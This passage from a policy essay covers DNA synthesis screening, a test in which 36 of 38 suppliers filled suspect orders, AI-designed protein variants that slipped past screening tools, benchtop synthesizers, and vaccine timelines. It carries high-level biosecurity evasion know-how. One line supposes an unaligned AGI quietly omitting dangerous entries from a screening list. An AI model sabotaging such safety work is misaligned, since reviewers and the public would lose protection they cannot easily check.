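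Suppose ten large companies sell 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and all screen their orders, while 90 small companies sell the rest and don't screen. Coverage is 80 percent by market share and 10 percent by number of suppliers. Market share gives the chance that an ordinary order gets screened. But someone with bad intentions can choose where to buy, so the percentage of suppliers that screen is a better measure of protection against that person.

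Measuring coverage also creates a risk. Sentinel also aims for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that bad actors should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of suppliers that don't screen would help a developer decide whether to start an offense-revealing task, but it would be at least as useful to an attacker. An independent body could collect the names privately and publish only the totals.

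### A test of 38 suppliers

A supplier may have a screening policy that doesn't work. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA fragments of a dangerous virus. With the FBI's approval, they placed the orders in the name of an organization that did no laboratory work. The suppliers should have refused the orders or at least asked questions, but 36 of 38 filled them.

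The pieces were harmless by themselves, and the researchers designed the orders to challenge the suppliers' checks, so the result doesn't mean that they would have missed 95 percent of all dangerous orders. Suppliers might have caught openly suspicious orders much more often. But a real attacker would also try not to look suspicious, so this was a fair test of the situation screening is meant for.

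The test shows why coverage has to count only companies whose screening works. A survey asking the 38 companies whether they screened would probably have produced a reassuring number. Sentinel's goals for 2030 have the same problem. One is that 90 percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If that means 90 percent of the companies that screen, and 80 percent of all companies screen, then 72 percent of companies would screen effectively. The field would have met both goals, but more than a quarter of companies might still fill a dangerous order.

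### Updating the tools against AI-designed proteins

Screening tools have mostly looked for sequences that resemble known threats. AI systems for designing proteins weaken this approach, because they can propose a protein that has a different sequence from a natural toxin but may do the same thing.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested four screening tools on DNA sequences for more than 70,000 AI-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The tools' performance varied greatly, and some missed many of the variants.

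The coauthors included people from four organizations that develop such tools: IBBIS, Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid. Developers wrote updates before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, much as a software maker fixes a flaw under coordinated disclosure. On average, the updated tools flagged about 97 percent of the variants the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function. Other scientists have to apply to IBBIS to see the most sensitive data.

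This impressive cooperation was a success for defensive research, but 97 percent is the detection rate of the updated tools, and most of the adoption lag comes after the update. Suppliers that don't screen get no benefit, and those that do screen benefit only if they run the new version of one of those tools. The US rules of 2024 let suppliers choose among commercial tools, open-source tools and software they had written themselves, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and an update to Battelle's product doesn't help a company that wrote its own.

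Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of suppliers screen and 70 percent of those run an updated tool that catches 97 percent of dangerous variants. A variant sent to a randomly chosen supplier would have a 41 percent chance of detection. Raising the tool's detection rate from 97 to 100 percent would add about one percentage point, while persuading every supplier to screen would add 27 points.

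The 97 percent figure also depends on the researchers' computer predictions of which variants would work, and it applies to the design tools of 2025. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that more capable AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. Screening tools therefore need upkeep, as other software does.

An AGI could speed up this work by writing better detection software, but this would be an awkward early defensive task because a good list of dangerous biological functions and the sequences that produce them would also help attackers. An AGI that might be unaligned could also leave something off the list on purpose, and reviewers would find a missing entry much harder to notice than an incorrect one.

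### American rules from 2024 to 2026

The US government has promoted screening mainly through research funding. On April 29, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework that required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. This requirement began on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. California set additional requirements for its public universities.

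Companies certified themselves and could either post a statement on their website or send one to the customer and the funding agency, according to *Manufacturers* (2024), a guide for machine makers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the requirement began, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, carried a notice that a new version would follow. The White House published it on November 5, 2026, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes was 15 months after the order's deadline.

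In the meantime, suppliers had little idea which rules to prepare for. ChinaTalk writes that the administration had "nixed" the framework, but in October 2026 *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still treated its next stage as due on October 13. From that day, suppliers were supposed to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. It replaced the whole framework 23 days after the deadline.

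A supplier that put off buying new software during those months acted sensibly. Uncertainty about rules slows adoption in a way that better screening technology can't fix, and it may have delayed even companies that wanted to comply.

Under the new, stricter policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy also makes them check who their customers are, report any order that screening flags, and store their records for eight years or longer. NIST will test both the tools and the suppliers, which addresses the weakness that the 38-supplier test exposed. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years,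 and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says the synthetic biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Endy also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. If NIST verifies the screening tools late, suppliers won't have verified tools on time.

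The screening methods existed long before the first framework. Even if everything goes to plan, a fully enforced version will come about three and a half years after that framework.

### Customers and suppliers outside the American policy

The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but they don't have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the May 2025 order also called for a strategy to cover work without federal money, but the policy states only that agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages" wider use.

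A bill in the US Congress could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that companies would face audits and fines of up to $750,000, or $500,000 for an individual.

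Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening by law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Gammack says companies that already screen support a requirement because they want their competitors to bear the same cost.

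Still, neither the bill nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed by mid-November 2026. NTI now hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year of enactment. If Congress passed such a bill in March 2027, the department could issue the rules as late as March 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

The European Commission included screening in its December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act. The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, though the American advocacy group ARI (2026) describes the act as must-pass legislation. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024.

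China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that Washington and Beijing discuss screening in their AI talks. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological agents on a government control list, but it does not specifically require screening of DNA orders.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Whom it reaches | From when |
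|---|---|---|---|
| **US framework, 2024** | Only as a condition of federal funding | Funded researchers and their suppliers | April 2025, replaced November 2026 |
| **US national policy, 2026** | As a condition of federal funding, with penalties | Funded researchers and their suppliers | In stages until October 2027 |
| **US Senate bill S. 3741** | No, still a bill | Would reach gene synthesis companies generally | No date |
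| **EU Biotech Act** | No, a proposal | Would reach suppliers in the EU market | After adoption |
| **UK guidance** | No | Suppliers and customers in the UK | October 2024 |
| **China's Biosecurity Law** | Yes, but with no specific duty to screen orders | Buyers of listed equipment and agents | April 2021 |

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions for selling to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. For example, a supplier in Asia that wants orders from federally funded American scientists will have to meet those conditions. This should work well for large exporters, but it gives no incentive to small companies that sell only in their own countries, which probably account for much of the uncovered share.

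### What benchtop synthesizers can do

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees an order. Any screening has to happen in the machine or through a service it contacts. Carter interviewed more than 30 experts for her 2023 report and expected a new generation of these machines to make it much easier for laboratories to print their own DNA. She warned that this could move the market away from the central suppliers that screening depends on.

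*Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), concluded that benchtop machines were not yet a practical alternative to ordering DNA from a supplier. Chemical machines for short strands have been on sale since the 1980s. A newer machine from DNA Script used enzymes, cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 nucleotides. IFP also doubted that benchtop machines would take over the market quickly, because central suppliers already sell DNA close to cost and can adopt the same technical improvements.

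IFP worked with professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus on what might come next.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Median | Middle half of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **First benchtop machine that makes 5,000 base pairs** | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| **First benchtop machine that makes 10,000 base pairs** | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| **Price of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030** | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
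| **Machines sold by 2030 that make 1,000 base pairs** | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| **Machines sold by 2030 that make 5,000 base pairs** | 54 | 11 to 172 |

The low sales forecasts are encouraging because a company that has sold 92 machines can keep a list of the buyers and call each one, whereas Microsoft could never contact the owner of every old Windows computer. If governments set rules before sales grow, the cost of covering nearly every long-strand machine should be modest.

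Monrad and colleagues report that, because of technical advances during 2026, screening gene-length DNA is no longer sufficient by itself. Their group is now also working on machines that make only short strands, the kind laboratories already own. The forecasts for 1,000 and 5,000 base pairs therefore leave out many of the machines that matter. Sales are also spreading to new countries. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* describes an agreement for a local distributor to sell DNA Script's machines in India.

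### Screening inside the machine

Carter recommended that manufacturers screen anyone who wants to buy or use a machine and make sure the machine's software checks every fragment before producing it. In voluntary guidance, the US health department similarly asks manufacturers to identify sequences of concern before synthesis and to verify their customers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

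A manufacturer can put the screening software and the list of sequences in the machine, or have the machine send each request to a central service. Some customers prefer the first design because they don't want a valuable drug sequence to leave the building, or because they work in a facility with no internet connection. IFP points out that the list in the machine goes out of date unless someone updates it, and that although the machine can refuse a job, nobody outside the laboratory learns about repeated attempts. A central service can use the latest list and alert someone to repeated attempts.

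IFP describes a compromise that keeps a benchtop machine offline but still depends on a current, central check. SecureDNA has already put it into practice. The user sends the request to the central service from another computer. If the service approves the sequence, it issues a digital certificate for that sequence alone, and the user carries the certificate to the machine on a small hardware device.

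AI may also improve offline screening. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a model that, according to its developer, Radical Numerics, can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline. Even if the model works as the company says, it would not solve the reporting problem, and the company would have to keep updating the copies in customers' machines.

The US policy of November 2026 largely favors the central approach. The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines, while the new policy also covers their operation. A machine may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorized, and NIST will set the conditions for limited offline use. For the machines it covers, this is probably the strongest such requirement so far.

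### Machines already in use

The policy applies only to new machines. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected that this leaves the many machines already in laboratories open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to.

Most synthesizers now in use could stay uncovered for years, because a laboratory that paid $292,000 for a working machine won't replace it just to get better screening. Machines sold before the rule takes effect will add to the number uncovered. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same weakness for products sold before it applies.

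As an invented example, suppose laboratories own 1,000 machines without the required screening when the rule begins. Each machine lasts ten years and their ages are evenly spread, so owners retire 100 of them a year. Every new machine has the required screening.

| After the rule begins | 1 year | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old machines still in use** | 900 | 500 | 200 |
| **Uncovered share if owners buy 100 new machines a year** | 90% | 50% | 20% |
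| **Uncovered share if owners buy 200 new machines a year** | 82% | 33% | 11% |
| **Old machines still in use if makers bought back half at the start** | 450 | 250 | 100 |

Higher sales of new machines lower the uncovered share but don't remove any old machines. After five years there are 500 old machines whether the uncovered share is 50 percent or 33 percent. A buyback reduces both the number of uncovered machines and their share. The number is the better measure of this threat, because someone who wants to avoid screening needs access to only one uncovered machine.

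The decline is also steady, unlike that of unpatched software, because owners in this example retire the same number of machines each year. It may stop before it reaches zero, because a well-maintained machine could run for much longer than ten years. The assumption that all new machines comply is also optimistic, because the American policy binds only buyers with federal funding. A private company may still be able to buy a new machine that doesn't meet the standard.

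For machines already sold, the manufacturer's cheapest option is a software update that adds screening or refreshes the screening list. This works if the machine has suitable hardware, the manufacturer still exists and the owner agrees to the change. Owners may refuse because they don't want outsiders to see confidential sequences. Much the same obstacles keep medical devices and industrial controllers on old software.

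A manufacturer has more influence if it controls the reagents, the chemicals and enzymes that a machine uses up. DNA Script's machine runs on the company's own reagents, so its owners have to keep buying from the company. Such a manufacturer could refuse to supply anyone who hasn't installed the latest screening software, which would extend that screening to old machines within months instead of years. IFP recommends standard procedures for screening reagent purchases. Withholding reagents is less effective for machines that run on ordinary chemicals, and a manufacturer may hesitate to threaten customers who have done nothing wrong unless a law makes its competitors do the same.

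Manufacturers can check a machine's first buyer, but resale is harder to track. A university that closes a laboratory may sell its machine to a dealer, who sells it to someone the manufacturer has never heard of. Carter's recommendation to screen users as well as buyers would cover the new owner if the manufacturer knows about the sale. Requiring transfers to be registered would help with that, as would designing machines to stop working until the manufacturer approves the new owner. Either measure would be easier to apply to future machines than to those already in laboratories.

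The United States and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, include synthesizers designed to make more than 1,500 base pairs in their export controls. These controls don't apply to sales within a country. IFP says that it is unclear how consistently the group's members follow its guidelines, and that someone has already violated the controls on benchtop devices.

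These remedies mostly need people to write rules, find machine owners and pay for replacements. None requires a scientific breakthrough, so an AGI's research labor would do little to speed them up. Monrad and colleagues consider benchtop security necessary for their 2030 goals, but write that, as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time".

Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one of many measures, partly because people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

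## How long vaccines, drugs and protective equipment take to reach people

If someone gets past synthesis screening and starts an outbreak, people have to rely on medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. Researchers can now design some vaccines within days, but getting a vaccine to most of the people who need it still takes many months in a rich country and can take years in a poor one.

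### From design to acceptance

To design a vaccine, researchers choose which part of the pathogen to show the immune system and which technology will carry it. They test the candidate in animals and then in people. In Phase 1 trials, they look for harmful effects in a few dozen volunteers, and in Phase 2 they compare doses in several hundred. In Phase 3, they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count the infections in each group. A regulator then decides whether to authorize the vaccine.

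Manufacturers have to scale up production of the active ingredient from the amount needed for a trial to enough for millions of people. They also fill sterile vials, package them and test each batch. Health services deliver the doses, and patients decide whether to accept them.

| Step | Usual time | Time in an emergency | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Months to years | Days to weeks, with a familiar technology | Preparing trial sites and factories |
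| **Animal tests** | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 3 months | Phase 1 |
| **Human trials** | 5 to 10 years | 8 to 12 months | Scale-up |
| **Authorization** | About a year | 2 to 4 weeks | The end of the trials, if the regulator reads results as they arrive |
| **Scale-up of the active ingredient** | 3 to 5 years with a new factory | 4 to 12 months in an existing one | All of the trials |
| **Filling, packaging and batch tests** | 1 to 3 months per batch | Several weeks per batch | Production of later batches |
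| **Delivery** | Months | Weeks to more than a year | Production of later batches |
| **Acceptance** | Months to years | Months to years | Public discussion can start during the trials |

These times are approximate and apply to vaccines. A drug follows much the same path, unless regulators have already approved it for another disease. A respirator needs no trials in patients, so its supply depends mostly on production and delivery.

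Overlapping the steps mainly costs money. A manufacturer that scales up during the trials may have to throw away every dose if the vaccine fails, so governments often have to take on that financial risk. But some steps can't overlap. Nobody can measure how well a vaccine protects until vaccinated people have been exposed to the disease, and general vaccination has to wait for the regulator's approval.

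### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for their mRNA vaccine. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body uses to make one of the virus's proteins, so once the technology exists, a vaccine for a new virus mostly needs a new sequence.

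| Date | Event | Time since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| **January 13, 2020** | Moderna's design is final | 2 days |
| **March 16, 2020** | First volunteer receives it | 65 days |
| **July 27, 2020** | Phase 3 begins | 198 days |
| **November 16, 2020** | Moderna announces that the vaccine protects | 310 days |
| **December 2, 2020** | Britain authorizes Pfizer and BioNTech's mRNA vaccine, the first to pass a full efficacy trial | 326 days |
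| **December 18, 2020** | The United States authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 days |
| **Mid-2021** | About half of people in high-income countries have had a first dose of some vaccine | About 18 months |
| **Early 2022** | About 10 percent of people in low-income countries have had one | About 2 years |
| **Mid-2022** | About 20 percent in low-income countries | About 2.5 years |
| **End of 2023** | About a third in low-income countries | About 4 years |

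High-income countries took roughly 540 days to get COVID-19 vaccines to half of their people, and designing Moderna's vaccine took two of those days. If an AGI had designed the same vaccine instantly, these countries would have reached half of their people two days sooner. About 340 days passed between the design and the vaccine's authorization, and it took a little over six months more to reach half of the population.

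In low-income countries, most of the delay came after authorization. Rich countries had reserved most of the early doses by contract. Indian factories were supposed to supply many of the others, but India restricted exports in the spring of 2021. When supply improved in 2022, many health services lacked freezers and staff, and many people had already had the disease and saw less need for a vaccine. Low-income countries as a group never vaccinated half of their population.

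Moderna had its vaccine sequence in January 2020, but nobody could know that it worked until large trials had tested it. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the same viral protein, and it was only about 48 percent effective. Moderna's two-day design also drew on years of research into related coronaviruses, which had shown how to hold that protein in the right shape. Scientific labor saved a lot of time in 2020, but mostly because people had done the work before the outbreak.

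### Protective equipment in 2020

Hospitals ran short of N95 respirators in 2020, although American regulators had been certifying these masks, which filter at least 95 percent of airborne particles, since 1995. In early March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million of them, or about 0.3 percent of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated a severe pandemic could require in a year. The government had handed out tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them.

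Factories couldn't fill the gap quickly. China made about half of the world's masks and needed them itself. Manufacturers elsewhere were short of melt-blown fabric, the filtering layer, and the machines that make it took months to build. During the shortage, nurses wore disposable respirators for days at a time.

A better disposable respirator would have made little difference that spring, because it would have needed the same factories and probably the same fabric. Reusable rubber respirators would have helped more, since one can last a worker for months. They were also an old design, but few hospitals had bought them.

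### The 100 Days Mission

After COVID-19, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission. The goal is to have approved rapid tests, a first authorized drug treatment, and an authorized vaccine ready for production at scale within 100 days after health authorities declare a pandemic threat. Modelers estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days could have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*.

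The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the latest assessment, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases it tracks had moved to a later trial phase since the previous assessment. Research funding fell by 18 percent for COVID-19 and 29 percent for the other diseases in fiscal 2024, before the larger American cuts of 2025. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

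Even if the 100-day goal were fully met, a vaccine would only become available on day 100, and it would still have to be produced at scale and delivered. A developer planning an offense-revealing task should expect protecting people to take longer than 100 days.

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since tested the mission. Scientists have known about the virus that caused it, Bundibugyo, since 2007, but nobody had finished a vaccine against it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and charities that pays for vaccine development, issued its first contracts within two weeks. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the Serum Institute of India made the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate in only 14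 days. Volunteers received the first doses of experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

No vaccine had been approved by day 100. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the first efficacy test of a vaccine made for this virus began on November 30, more than six months after the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses by then, because CEPI and its partners had accepted the risk that the doses might prove useless.

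The outbreak grew in the meantime. Congo had more than 7,200 confirmed cases on September 13, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and more than 12,100 on November 30. Results from the vaccine trial are expected in early 2027, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

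Starting with a finished vaccine saved less time than one might expect. Regulators had already licensed Ervebo against a related Ebola virus, and laboratory and animal tests suggest that it may also offer some protection against Bundibugyo. Yet on October 13 it was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval to enter the trial, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The trial began later that month, about five months into the emergency.

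Delivery may be harder still. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) describes violence against health workers and new cases among people whom nobody was monitoring. The trial vaccinates contacts of patients, so untraced contacts make the vaccine harder to test as well as to deliver. Doctors Without Borders is also worried about the price. Lurie and Kelland of CEPI say the organization needs another $128 million to keep the program on schedule. They have an interest in saying so, but their account of the delays matches the dates.

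### Which steps AI could shorten

The secretariat's report credits AI with cutting development timelines "from years to months", which may be right for discovery. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced VaxSeer, a system that predicts which flu strains a vaccine should target, and its choices for past seasons did better than the WHO's. Other researchers used AI predictions of protein structure to map the surface proteins of the virus family that includes dengue and Zika. This kind of work helps most with unfamiliar viruses and with vaccines against whole families, where design would take much longer than two days.

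AI could also replace some laboratory work. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs and replace them with methods such as computer models and small devices that imitate human organs. But if a possibly unaligned AGI designed the drug, the regulator would need safety models that the AGI had no part in making.

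Human trials are harder to speed up because the body needs time to respond. Moderna's two doses were 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. On that schedule, the injections and follow-up would take about 88 of the 100 days. A one-dose vaccine would need less time. A vaccine built on a familiar technology would too if regulators accepted a shorter follow-up, which is one reason to test vaccine technologies between outbreaks.

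An efficacy trial also has to wait for enough infections. AI may help researchers choose places where the disease is about to spread, and CEPI is paying for outbreak forecasts in Congo partly for this purpose. Researchers could avoid this wait if they found a correlate of protection, a measurement such as an antibody level that predicts whether a vaccinated person will resist the disease. Regulators could then judge a vaccine from blood samples taken within weeks. The Ellison Institute and the University of Oxford are using AI to look for such measurements in data from volunteers whom researchers deliberately infected. For a new pathogen, however, the data linking a measurement to protection don't exist yet.

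The health organization PATH has used AI to improve mRNA production. Better methods can get more doses out of a factory, but a new factory still has to be built, equipped and inspected. Manufacturers in poorer countries also face long waits for enzymes, lipids and disposable parts. Even if an AGI planned all of this very well, manufacturers would still have to wait for deliveries.

Vaccination depends on people's consent. In Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026), CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, warns that anti-vaccine sentiment could reduce vaccination in a future pandemic. The FDA has approved an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna, but Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster flu*, expects public skepticism about mRNA to limit the vaccine's effect. People who distrust a vaccine from a familiar company may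 be more suspicious of one from an AGI, particularly if the AGI's developers say they can't confirm its aims.

### American funding since August 2025

The United States funds so much of this research that its decisions affect everyone's readiness. On August 5, 2025, the US health department (HHS, 2025) announced the end of mRNA vaccine development under its biodefense agency, BARDA. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists 22 affected projects, including a Moderna vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, and says the department had also rejected proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi. The secretariat thinks $500 million was probably the contracts' maximum value, so the amount withdrawn may have been less.

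The department's reason was that mRNA vaccines do not work against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 trials, which found strong protection against illness. Protection against infection did fade as the virus changed. The FDA, which is part of the department, approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine a year after the department gave this reason.

Some final-stage contracts continued despite the withdrawal, but HHS would start no new mRNA projects under BARDA, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS to stop funding mRNA vaccine development under BARDA*. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that mRNA projects elsewhere in the department were unaffected.

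BARDA also made cuts outside mRNA. On the same day, it partly terminated a trial of Vaxart's COVID-19 vaccine pill, which roughly halved the number of participants. The pill needs no needle or refrigeration, so if it works, it could ease delivery and acceptance, which were the slowest steps in poor countries. In June 2026, Vaxart (2026) announced that about $29 million more had become available to finish the trial. Total funding was $116 million lower than before, and the company expects the main results in the first half of 2027.

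Other funders have replaced part of the American money. The United States canceled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in 2025, and CEPI gave $54.3 million in December to continue its late-stage development. CEPI has also committed up to $58.5 million to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). The US State Department helps support CEPI's Bundibugyo program, which includes an mRNA vaccine, even though another part of the American government has stopped funding new mRNA vaccines.

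### Factories and stockpiles

The world has more vaccine factories than it had in 2020, but they are unevenly spread. The capacity figures below come from the secretariat, with the European reserve treated as a yearly rate. The other columns show capacity divided by 52 weeks and by current populations.

| Capacity, existing or planned | Doses per year | Doses per week | Weeks to make two doses for every resident |
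|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union's reserve for vaccines and other products** | Up to 325 million | 6.3 million | 144 |
| **Moderna's center in Britain (mRNA)** | Up to 250 million | 4.8 million | 29 |
| **Moderna's factory in Canada (mRNA)** | Up to 100 million | 1.9 million | 43 |
| **Butantan Institute in Brazil (several technologies)** | Over 650 million | 12.5 million | 34 |

These are upper limits, and Europe has other factories outside its reserve. The number of doses also depends on how much mRNA each dose contains. Moderna's first COVID-19 vaccine contained 100 micrograms per dose and Pfizer's contained 30, so the same amount of mRNA made more than three times as many Pfizer doses.

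Regional manufacturers supply 29 percent of the vaccines needed in Southeast Asia, 25 percent in Latin America, and 1 percent in Africa. CEPI wants to secure access to manufacturing capacity for one to two billion doses in regions like these, under a plan that starts in 2027. Giving everyone in the world two doses would take about 16 billion.

A factory left idle loses its trained staff, so the secretariat recommends that surge factories make routine products between emergencies. These factories then need to switch products quickly when an emergency begins. Sanofi has built two factories, in France and Singapore, that it says can switch vaccines in less than two weeks instead of several months.

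Stockpiled supplies can reach people sooner than newly manufactured ones, if they work against the disease that is spreading. Several governments hold flu antivirals such as oseltamivir and baloxavir, but it is uncertain how well these work against the H5N1 viruses now circulating, and nobody has completed a human trial of a treatment specifically for H5N1. Regulators have licensed at least 20 vaccines against H5 flu, but many are made using chicken eggs, which could become scarce in a bird flu outbreak. An mpox vaccine existed well before the recent epidemic in Africa, but the WHO and its partners have delivered only about 1.8 million doses to 15 countries.

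New antivirals may be slow to arrive. The United States has closed a group of research centers that looked for them, and the secretariat found that funding had been cut more steeply for drugs than for any other kind of countermeasure.

The White House said in January 2022 that the US stockpile held more than 750 million N95 respirators, and it offered the public 400 million of them. The remaining 350 million would give each of the country's roughly 22 million health workers about 16, or three weeks' supply at one per shift. Disposable respirators usually have a shelf life of about five years. Unless the government has replaced the ones it bought in 2020 and 2021, many are now at or past that age.

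### Defenses that can be in place beforehand

Some defenses work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. A respirator filters out particles whatever virus they carry. Ventilation and air filters remove infectious particles from a room, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in the air. People can buy or install all of these years before an outbreak, but developers can't match a vaccine to a new pathogen until someone has identified it.

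This difference determines what a developer may count as coverage before starting an offense-revealing task. A vaccine that doesn't exist yet protects nobody on the day an attacker obtains the knowledge, however quickly companies could make one. Counting it would be like counting a software patch that its maker promises to write after the first attack.

| Defense | What to count before the task starts |
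|---|---|
| **Cleaner air and germicidal light** | Share of the time people spend together indoors that they spend in treated rooms |
| **Respirators** | Share of people who have one that fits, and enough replacements |
| **Broad-spectrum drugs** | Share of people who could get a course in time, for agents that the drug is known to stop |
| **Vaccine against a known agent** | Share of people already vaccinated |
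| **Vaccine against an unknown agent** | Nothing |
| **Standby factory capacity** | No coverage, but a rate of supply after a start-up time |

Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air protect people only while they are in rooms that have them, so counting installed lamps doesn't measure people's exposure elsewhere. Around 1940, researchers put lamps in some Philadelphia classrooms, and measles spread less there than in classrooms without them. A later trial in rural New York had less clear results, perhaps because the children also rode together on school buses without lamps.

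Drugs deserve more caution than physical barriers, because an attacker who has seen an AGI's list of the threats that today's medicines miss will pick one of them, and the stockpiled drugs will be of little use. Choosing a pathogen that gets through a good filter is much harder. But an attacker could choose one that spreads by touch or in food, which respirators and clean air would do little to stop.

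Respirators stored in a warehouse before an attack protect people only after delivery, and their owner should record how many days that takes. A hospital that gives each nurse a reusable respirator has removed most of that delay.

### Counting standby capacity

Standby capacity still matters, because it limits how long an outbreak can go on. A useful way to record it is as doses per week after a stated start-up time. The start-up time has to include design, trials, authorization and preparing the factory. If delivery keeps up with production, then the share of people vaccinated after t weeks is

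c(t) = R × (t − s) / (d × P)

until it reaches 1 − f. Here s is the start-up time in weeks, R is the number of doses per week, d is the number of doses each person needs, and P is the population. Coverage is zero before week s. The floor f comes from people who refuse or whom health services never reach. Coverage rises in a straight line, unlike the early rush of software patching, because production sets the pace.

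Take an invented country of 100 million people that needs two doses each, with a floor of 25 percent.

| Share vaccinated | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 million doses a week after 20 weeks** | Week 30 | Week 40 | Week 50 |
| **The same, with start-up cut to 16 weeks** | Week 26 | Week 36 | Week 46 |
| **10 million doses a week after 20 weeks** | Week 25 | Week 30 | Week 35 |

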